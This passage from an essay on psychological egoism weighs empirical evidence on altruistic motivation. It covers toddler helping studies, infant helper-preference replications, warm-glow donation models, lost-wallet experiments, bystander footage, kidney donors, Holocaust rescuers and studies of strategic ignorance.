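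In six of the ten tasks, the children did so significantly more often when the adult needed help. Twenty-two of the 24 helped at least once, usually within ten seconds and before he had looked at them. To help, they had to understand what he was trying to do, which is not always easy. If a book slips off a pile, for example, a child has to know that he wanted it on top.

Warneken and his colleagues later found that toddlers would stop playing with a new toy or climb over obstacles to help, and that they helped when their parents were not in the room. These findings count against the suggestion that the toddlers helped only because they were bored or obeying a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that chimpanzees sometimes help spontaneously too, which suggests that the tendency may be much older than our species.

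Warneken and Tomasello reported another experiment in 2008, with children aged 20 months. At first, some of the children got a material reward each time they helped, others got praise, and others got nothing. Afterwards, the children who had received material rewards were less likely to help than those in either of the other groups.

If the children had been helping in order to get things, we would expect rewards to make them keener. Instead, the rewarded children lost interest, perhaps because they were disappointed when the rewards stopped. But the children who had never received a reward were still helping, so they evidently did not need to expect one.

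### Praise, company and the size of a pupil

None of this shows that toddlers have altruistic desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that these experiments do much less than Batson's to rule out selfish motives. The children may have learned at home that helping brings rewards, or they may have wanted approval. The encyclopedia replies, correctly, that children seem to learn only later to manage their reputations in sophisticated ways, but a toddler can enjoy a smile without thinking about her reputation. Praise did not reduce helping in the 2008 experiment, so that result does not rule out approval as a motive.

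Toddlers also like to join in with whatever adults are doing, and picking up a clothespin is a way to take part. The controls partly answer this objection, since a child who only wanted company could also have brought back the clothespin that the adult had thrown down. But an adult who is stretching out his hand more obviously invites a child to join in.

In 2012, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello found a way to distinguish wanting to help someone from wanting that person to be helped. They measured the pupils of two-year-olds, because people's pupils widen when they are emotionally aroused. The children watched an adult who needed something she could not reach. Some children were free to help her, others had to stay where they were while a second adult helped, and the rest saw nobody help.

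The children's pupils were wider when nobody helped than when somebody did, and it made little difference whether the helper was the child or the second adult. If the children had wanted praise or a chance to join in, they should have remained frustrated when the second adult helped. Like Batson's high-empathy students, they seem to have cared more about whether the person was helped than about who did the helping.

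But pupil width measures how aroused a child is, not what she wants. A child who is upset by seeing an adult struggle, and wants only to stop feeling that way, will also calm down when a second adult helps. To test this explanation, an experimenter would have to give the children an easy way to escape their distress, as Batson did with adults. Warneken's toddlers could have gone back to their toys, but they would still have been in the room with the adult.

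### Do babies prefer helpers?

Psychologists have also looked for signs of concern in babies too young to help anyone. In an experiment that J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in 2007, babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. When the experimenters offered the babies both characters, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

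Other laboratories had mixed success repeating this. Researchers from 37 laboratories then followed one agreed procedure in a project called ManyBabies 4. They tested 1,018 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and could use the results from 567. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 49% of the babies chose the helper. In a control, where the characters pushed an object that was not trying to climb, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split.

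This is strong evidence that most babies of this age do not prefer the helper in the hill test, or that any preference is much weaker than the 2007 result suggested. Babies may still show such a preference in other tests or develop one later. Hutcheson claimed that children side with kindness in stories once they understand language, which these babies were too young to do.

The result also does not undermine Warneken and Tomasello's experiments, because their toddlers were about a year older and actually helped. People often cite the two kinds of study together as evidence that humans are born kind, and that case is now weaker. But the hill test could never have provided much evidence of altruistic desire, because a baby might reach for the helper expecting it to be useful to her, just as an adult egoist prefers generous neighbours.

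### Desires that began with a reward

Suppose a boy's parents praise him whenever he visits his grandmother. At first he goes for the praise. Years later his parents are dead, nobody knows he goes, and he wants his grandmother to be comfortable. Is his desire altruistic, given where it came from?

Piccinini and Schulz think we have to consider how a desire arose as well as what it is for. They call a desire egoistically produced if it comes from a mechanism that evolved only because it increased an organism's own reproductive success. Their main example is learning from rewards, which even sea slugs can do. A desire is altruistically produced if the mechanism evolved at least partly because it increased the reproductive success of others. An inborn urge to soothe a crying baby might be an example.

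They consider the grandson's desire altruistic in content but egoistically produced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they still count it as altruism, but of a "non-classical" kind, because he has the desire only as a result of having benefited from it himself. They reserve "classical" altruism for desires without this history.

The distinction is useful for studying how kindness develops, but it can obscure what egoists and their opponents disagree about. Piccinini and Schulz also count instrumental desires for another's good as non-classically altruistic, which would include Lincoln's desire to save the piglets, as he explained it. An egoist could then agree that altruism exists without changing their view.

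May's example of thirst suggests a simpler answer, that only the content of an ultimate desire decides whether it is altruistic. If the grandson wants his grandmother's comfort for its own sake, his desire is altruistic, even though he would never have had it without the praise. People acquire many of their ultimate desires in odd ways; for example, a woman may take up the violin to please a teacher and end up loving music.

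In 1964, when many psychologists explained all learning by rewards, the American philosopher Michael Slote argued that altruistic desires might turn out to depend on selfish ones, because they die out once the rewards stop. May replies that psychologists have since largely abandoned that theory of learning. Even if a learned desire does die out without rewards, it may not have been instrumental, because a desire can need occasional rewards to survive without being a desire for those rewards. If the grandson gradually stopped caring about his grandmother because she was never pleased to see him, it would not follow that he had only ever wanted to see her pleased with him. We would have to know whether he visited her because he *believed* that he would get something out of it.

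How a desire arose may matter more to a follower of Kant, who wants to know whether the grandson deserves credit for it, since he was lucky to have parents who praised him for the right things. But whether he deserves credit is a question about moral worth, and the answer does not change whose good he wants.

The same distinction applies to the toddlers. A child who picks up the clothespin because she expects a smile has an egoistic motive, but if earlier smiles have left her simply wanting the man to have his clothespin back, her motive is altruistic. So the objection that her parents may have rewarded her for helping counts against altruism only if she still helps for the reward.

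## Evidence from ordinary life: families, gifts, rescues and lost wallets

Adults often give up far more to help others than a toddler does by fetching a clothespin. They lose sleep, give money and occasionally donate a kidney, sometimes for people who will never find out who helped them. It is harder outside a laboratory to know what else the helpers might have wanted, but their sacrifices are real, and some cases remove a selfish motive as effectively as Batson's sealed envelopes did.

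An altruistic act need not be a sacrifice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man too ill to use his theatre ticket phones the box office so that someone else can have it. But sacrifices are relevant to a doctrine weaker than egoism, which holds that people may care about others for their own sake but never knowingly make themselves worse off for them. According to the encyclopedia, there is no good argument for this doctrine, and it is more likely that people vary a great deal in this respect.

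### Parents, wills and life insurance

A father who sits up with his sick daughter might hope that she will look after him when he is old. But many parents spend decades caring for a severely disabled child who will never be able to look after them, and we would expect them to do much less if parents generally acted on that hope. Egoists can say that these parents are avoiding guilt or their neighbours' disapproval, but they must then assume that such motives are strong enough to replace the hope of being looked after whenever that hope is absent.

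A will can be useful to the person who makes it, even though they will be dead before anyone inherits, so wills may be weaker evidence of unselfishness than they look. In 1985 the economists Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers found that adult children visited and phoned their elderly parents more often when the parents had more wealth to leave, but only in families with more than one child, where a parent could plausibly threaten to leave the money to somebody else.

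Some inheritances are hardly gifts, because people don't know when they will die, so they save for a long old age and may die with money left over. Another economist, Michael Hurd, reported in 1987 that retired Americans with children spent their savings no more slowly than those without.

Life insurance largely avoids these difficulties. A simple term policy pays nothing if the holder outlives it, so nobody buys one as savings for old age. And a man of thirty-five with children aged two and four is not trying to get them to phone him. The best egoistic reading is that he wants to stop worrying:

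- ultimate desire for peace of mind → belief that a policy will end his worry about his family → desire that they have money if he dies → monthly payments

This explanation assumes that paying for twenty years is the easiest way to stop worrying. He could also avoid thinking about his death, as many parents without insurance seem to do. He may also want his wife to think well of him, but then he should care more about her knowing that he has a policy than about how much it would pay.

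The egoistic reading also implies that a worthless policy would suit him just as well, as long as he never found out. This is hard to believe of most parents, and philosophers have invented cases to illustrate the point.

### The comforting lie

Suppose a father has to choose between two futures. In one, his ill daughter recovers and lives happily abroad, but he believes for the rest of his life that she is dead. In the other, she stays ill and miserable, but cheerful forged letters convince him she is well. Either way, he will forget that he chose.

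Most parents would probably say they would choose their daughter's recovery. A hedonist seems bound to predict that they would choose the letters, which would bring them years of contentment instead of grief.

Sober and Wilson worked out the hedonist's best reply to a similar example, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives people any experiences they like. In the father's case, the hedonist would say that the thought of abandoning his daughter is unbearable at the moment he has to decide, so he chooses her recovery to escape that feeling, even though he will grieve later.

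The reply assumes the father would trade decades of contentment for a few seconds of relief. That isn't absurd, because people often give too much weight to how they feel at the moment, as Kant's man with gout did. But suppose a doctor offers the father an injection that will take away his horror before he decides. If he only wants to be rid of the horror, he should accept the injection and then choose the letters. If the hedonist says the father would refuse because the thought of the injection horrifies him too, we can imagine removing that horror as well, and the hedonist will have to appeal to yet another.

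An egoist who is not a hedonist might say that a daughter's health is part of her father's own good, whether or not he knows she is healthy. But if her happiness makes him better off even while he mourns her, then "his own good" already includes hers. Hobbes's premise about voluntary acts has the same ambiguity.

The example is strong evidence against hedonism if parents would choose as they say they would. We can't check, and people like to think well of themselves as parents.

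Some parents have faced a choice a little like this one. In 1938 and 1939, families in Germany, Austria and Czechoslovakia sent nearly 10,000 children, most of them Jewish, to safety in Britain. Many parents knew they might never see their children again, and many never did. They could take comfort in thinking the children were safe, so the case does not rule out a selfish motive. But a parent who mainly wanted comfort could have kept the child at home and hoped for the best, as people often do when the truth is frightening.

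### Would you give less if somebody else had given?

Evolution gives us some reason to expect the parents in these cases to care about their own children. For gifts to strangers, economists distinguish a donor who cares about the recipient from one who enjoys giving by looking at what the donor does when somebody else gives first.

A donor who wants a child to have books should give less if the child already has some. In economists' model of "pure altruism", the donor cares only about how much she keeps and how much the recipient gets in total, not who the money comes from. If the government taxes her $6 and spends it on the child, she will cut her own gift by exactly $6, which economists call complete crowd-out.

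Real donors often cut their gifts by less than this. In 1989 the American economist James Andreoni proposed that people also get a "warm glow" from the act of giving. A donor who gets this glow from giving, but not from paying a tax, will not treat the tax as a full substitute for her gift.

A common version of the model says that a donor chooses her gift to make this sum as large as possible:

- a × ln(what she keeps) + b × ln(what the child gets in total) + c × ln(her own gift)

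Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, which means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and show how much she cares about each thing. Consider three invented donors. Alice cares about the child's total but not about her own part in it (a = 0.4, b = 0.6, c = 0). Wendy cares only about the act of giving (a = 0.5, b = 0, c = 0.5). Maria cares about both (a = 0.4, b = 0.5, c = 0.1). A foundation gives the child a fixed sum, and each donor decides how much to add:

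| Foundation gives | Donor has | Alice adds | Wendy adds | Maria adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $46 | $26.00 | $23.00 | $26.30 |
| $10 | $40 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.91 |
| $28 | $46 | $16.40 | $23.00 | $20.03 |
| $34 | $40 | $10.40 | $20.00 | $15.68 |

In the second row, Alice and Wendy both give $20, so nobody could distinguish their motives by that gift alone. When the foundation raises its contribution from $10 to $34, Alice cuts her gift almost in half, and Wendy doesn't change hers.

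The only difference between the top two rows is that $6 has moved from the donor to the foundation, as it would with a tax. Alice gives $6 less. Maria gives $5.39 less, which is 90% crowd-out. In the bottom two rows, where the child already has a lot, the same change makes Maria give only $4.35 less, which is about 73% crowd-out. Another dollar does less for the child in this case, so the pleasure of giving makes up more of Maria's reason to give.

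This is why a single measurement can mislead. In *Why Do People Give*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) showed that crowd-out of 80% fits both a donor who cares mostly about the recipient and one who cares only about the warm glow and gives less because she has less money. They therefore measured crowd-out at a low and a high level of giving by others, using the four combinations in the table and two more.

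The researchers paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had suffered serious fire damage. The American Red Cross would bring each child books, and the students knew that only they and the foundation were paying for the books. The students made all six decisions anonymously, and the researchers carried out one of them, chosen at random.

The students gave about $21 on average. When the foundation gave little, crowd-out was 94%, or 97% after correcting for students who gave everything or nothing. The researchers could not distinguish this from complete crowd-out. When the foundation gave a lot, crowd-out was 77%, or 82% with the correction. A mixture of motives like Maria's predicts this fall, though the evidence for it was only moderately strong (p = 0.07).

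The researchers also estimated how much weight each student gave to the child's benefit and to the warm glow of giving. They classed 37 students as pure altruists, 33 as mixed, and 8 as motivated only by the warm glow, and could not classify the other 7. These numbers are rough because each student made only six decisions. But most students evidently cared how many books the child got, and not only about having given some.

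Kant's cheerful helper, who wanted to spread the joy himself, sounds rather like Wendy, and the experiment suggests that few donors are like him. But the experiment doesn't refute Hobbes. A student who gives only to stop feeling sad about a child without books will also give less when the child already has some, so a person can be a "pure altruist" in the economists' sense without having an altruistic desire.

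The term "warm glow" is also misleading. Suppose a woman gives a tenth of her income to charity because she thinks she ought to, whatever other people give. The model would classify her with Wendy, even if giving brings her no pleasure. So some of what economists attribute to the warm glow may be a sense of duty.

People who help others in order to feel good themselves may have trouble getting that feeling. According to the World Happiness Report (2025), helpers benefit most when they want to help others rather than to feel good themselves.

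Economists have applied the same reasoning to families. In 1997 Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff studied American parents who were giving money to their grown-up children. If such parents were like Alice, moving a dollar of income from the child to the parents should make the parents give the child a dollar more. The researchers estimated that they would give less than 13 cents more. This is strong evidence against the model but weaker evidence against parental love, because a father who sends each of his three daughters $100 at Christmas, whatever they earn, may want to be fair to them or may not know what they earn.

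### Lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested how people treat a stranger's property when they could keep it. Their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, an assistant walked into a bank, hotel, post office, museum, police station or similar place, gave the wallet to an employee at the counter, claimed to have found it in the street, and left in a hurry.

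The wallets were transparent cases containing a grocery list, a key, and business cards with a man's name and email address. Some also contained local money worth $13.45. The researchers then waited to see whether the employee emailed the owner.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger.

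Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain this, since security cameras and witnesses made little difference to the pattern. In surveys, people did not say they would expect a bigger reward for returning more money. The researchers also collected some of the wallets and found over 98% of the money still there, so employees weren't reporting the wallets and keeping the cash.

Concern for the owner cannot easily explain the rise on its own. Each extra dollar the owner would lose is a dollar the employee would gain by keeping the wallet. If the employee cares less about a stranger than about herself, more money should make her more likely to keep it. Cohn and colleagues think the rise occurs because people do not want to see themselves as thieves. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

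May writes that an egoist would say people return lost wallets to avoid feeling guilty. Cohn gave a similar explanation when he told the University of Zurich that people's "self-image as an honest person" matters more to them than a short-term gain. But a woman who returns a wallet because stealing is wrong will also dislike thinking of herself as a thief, so we can't tell from the money whether she was protecting her self-image or acting on principle.

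A key in the wallet is better evidence of concern for the owner, because it is useless to anyone else. In the three countries where they used the larger sum, the researchers left the key out of some wallets that contained $13.45. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key. In the surveys, the key made no reliable difference to whether keeping the wallet would feel like stealing. So some employees wrote to the owner because he would need his key, or perhaps because they would feel bad if he were locked out. To separate these motives, the researchers would have had to give some employees a good excuse not to write, as Batson did in his experiments on guilt.

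Dealing with lost property may also be part of the employees' job, so the study doesn't show what people do with a wallet they find in an empty street. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost Wallet Found Honesty* suggests that the assistants set an example by handing the wallet in. That could have raised the rates generally, but it doesn't explain the effect of the key, since the assistants set the same example every time.

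The sharpest dispute was about China, which came last in the study. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment there and went back to see whether employees had kept the wallets safe. Few employees sent an email, but the researchers recovered about 78% of the 496 wallets. They concluded that emails alone are a poor measure of honesty, especially in more collectivist cultures, where people may look after a wallet until the owner comes for it.

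Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, replied that the link Yang and colleagues had reported between collectivism and safekeeping within China came from a statistical error. They also noted that among recovered wallets that had contained money, the money was missing from 13% of those nobody had emailed about and 5% of those somebody had, though this difference might be due to chance. Even if they are right, an employee who puts a wallet in a drawer for its owner is behaving honestly, and the original study counted her with employees who stole the wallets.

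In *Randomized studies in China*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) replaced the email address with a code for WeChat, the messaging app most people in China use. They handed in 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing, and employees reported 59.3% of them. In an online survey, a key made people more concerned for the owner, and money made them more afraid of being a thief. But people were more suspicious of a wallet without money, which they thought might be part of a scam. This suspicion may be another reason, unrelated to kindness or honesty, why people report wallets with money more often.

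These criticisms make it unwise to rank countries by honesty, but they barely weaken the finding about the key, which comes from comparing similar wallets within the same three countries.

### Bystanders, donors and rescuers

Returning a wallet takes a few minutes, but stopping a fight could be dangerous. For half a century, psychologists have found that a person is less likely to step in during an emergency when other people are present. In *Would I be helped*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) instead examined how often *anybody* helps, using security-camera footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten conflicts, and Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) reports that typically three or four did.

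This is reassuring if you are the victim, but it doesn't show that most people help. Suppose 16 people are watching and each has a 14% chance of stepping in, whatever the others do. Most of them would usually do nothing, but the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.86¹⁶, or about 91%.

The footage also doesn't show why people stepped in. Some may have been friends of the people fighting. According to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*, the cameras were in areas with many bars and nightclubs, where some bystanders may have been drinking. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners*, found that people who intervened seldom became victims themselves.

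Giving a kidney to a stranger is a better test of how much people will give up. The donor has major surgery, with about a 3 in 10,000 risk of death, and often never meets the recipient. Donors usually go through months of medical tests and can withdraw at any time.

In 2014 the psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues scanned the brains of 19 such donors and 20 similar people who had not donated. On average the donors had a larger right amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, and it responded more strongly to photographs of frightened faces. Earlier studies had found the reverse in people with psychopathic traits, who care unusually little about others. In 2017 Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues asked donors and others to choose between keeping money and sharing it. Most people shared much less with distant acquaintances than with people close to them, but the drop was far smaller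 among the donors.

The samples were small, and a strong reaction to a frightened face might be the same pain that Hobbes relieved by giving the old man sixpence. But the wish to escape an unpleasant sight is a poor explanation for donating a kidney. Hobbes had the old man in front of him, whereas donors have to look for someone who needs a kidney, and could avoid distress by not thinking about kidney disease, as nearly everyone else does. They might still want self-respect or a reward in heaven.

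Some helpers have no time to weigh such benefits. May's example is Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist may say that Pam wanted to feel like a hero, or feared what people would say if she left him there. In 2014 David Rand and Ziv Epstein collected published interviews with 51 winners of the Carnegie Hero Medal, an American award for civilians who risk their lives to save others. They asked other people to rate how impulsively or deliberately each hero had acted. The raters judged that most had acted on impulse, even when they had enough time to think.

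If Pam went through the door before she thought about anything, she probably wasn't calculating how people would admire her. This supports Hume's view that intricate selfish reasoning is too weak to explain strong feeling, but it doesn't rule out a simple desire to end her own horror. The evidence also comes from interviews after the event, when people expect heroes to be modest and would like to hear them say "I just did it."

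People who hid Jews from the Nazis had much more time to think, often years. Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 rescuers for *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) and asked what first led them to help. They classed 37% as responding mainly to the suffering of a particular person. Another 52% were following the expectations of a group they belonged to, such as a church or a resistance network, and 11% were acting on a moral principle of their own.

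If these figures are roughly right, altruistic desire was important but was not the usual starting point, and neither was anything much like Kant's respect for the moral law. But the rescuers were recalling their motives some forty years later, and a pastor's appeal may have worked because it made people think about the families in danger.

The Oliners counted people as rescuers only if they had risked their lives without any outside reward, so their book can't be used to estimate how many people helped Jews for money, as some did. This selection doesn't make the remaining cases easier for an egoist to explain. A family that took in a fugitive could expect to be shot or sent to a camp if the Germans found out, and refusing was much safer. Continuing to shelter the fugitive is weaker evidence of unselfish concern, because a fugitive the family turned out might be caught and give them away.

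These cases count most against the doctrine that people never knowingly make themselves worse off for others. A defender of the doctrine would have to say that each rescuer expected to feel so guilty after refusing that risking his own life and a child's seemed better for him.

### Preferring not to know

Other experiments make people look much worse. In 2007 the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave students two options. Option A paid the student $6 and an anonymous partner $1. Option B paid each $5. Fourteen of 19 students chose B and gave up a dollar to be fair.

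The researchers then offered another group of students the same $6 from A and $5 from B, but did not tell them what the partner would get. There was an even chance that the partner's payments were swapped, which would make A better for both of them. The students could find out for free by clicking a button.

Fourteen of 32 didn't click. Of the 16 whose payments were in fact the same as in the original game, only 6 chose the fair option.

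A student who wants her partner to do well has a reason to click, but one who mainly wants to think well of herself has a reason not to, because she can then take the $6 and tell herself that it may have been best for both of them. So many of the students who were fair in the original game were probably avoiding the thought that they were selfish. Kant was addressing much the same temptation when he advised people not to stay away from sickrooms.

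In 2023, Linh Vu and four colleagues combined the results of later experiments of this kind, which included 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. About 40% of people avoided learning the consequences of their choices. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid knowing the consequences than when the researchers told them.

Some people may have skipped the information because they were in a hurry or didn't care, rather than to give themselves an excuse. But Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to find out were more generous than people who were told without asking. We would expect this if those who cared less had chosen to stay ignorant.

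This is good evidence that much everyday generosity is weaker and more self-regarding than it looks, but not that all of it is. About 60% of people did find out, although the information could not earn them any money and might make them feel obliged to give something up. Someone who wanted only money and a clear conscience would have done better not to look. Those who looked may have been curious or thought they had a duty to know, but some probably wanted the other person to do well.

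### Why kind people say they are selfish

An egoist can point out that people often give selfish reasons for their own good deeds, as when volunteers say that the work gets them out of the house. The American psychologist Dale Miller argued in *The Norm of Self-Interest* (1999) that such remarks are weaker evidence than they seem. In his view, Americans learn that people *do* act from self-interest and come to think they *should*, so they feel awkward about caring for something in which they have no stake. They give a selfish reason because it sounds more sensible.

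Miller and Rebecca Ratner found in 1998 that people overestimate how selfish others are. They asked students whether they would give blood, either for $15 or for nothing. Of the students, 73% said they would do it for money and 63% for free, but they guessed that 62% of others would do it for money and only 33% for free.

In a 2002 study with John Holmes and Melvin Lerner, Miller found that people gave more to a charity when it offered them a candle in return. The candle increased giving most when the need was serious, which suggests that people didn't simply want candles. They seem to have wanted to help and to have welcomed an excuse that made the donation look like a purchase. This is the reverse of the excuse that Dana's students used, and people may well use both.

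The wallet study gives more evidence of the same mistake. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict what share of wallets Americans would report. On average they guessed 73% for wallets with no money, 65% for those with $13.45 and 55% for those with $94.15, but the actual rate rose with the amount of money. A group of 279 leading economists did somewhat better, but they did not expect a rise either.

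According to the World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing*, people in the 40 countries returned wallets at 1.8 times the rate that survey respondents expected of strangers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the respondents were not thinking specifically of wallets handed to an employee at a counter. But in Toronto, where researchers dropped wallets around the city, people expected strangers to return 23% of them, and strangers returned over 80%.

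Miller's argument gives us a reason to discount what people say when they call themselves selfish, much as we discount a man's claims about his own generosity. Lincoln, for example, had just been arguing that everybody is selfish when he explained why he had saved the piglets, and he could hardly have given an unselfish reason without losing the argument. But Miller's argument does not show that people who call themselves selfish are wrong, and some volunteers really do want to get out of the house.
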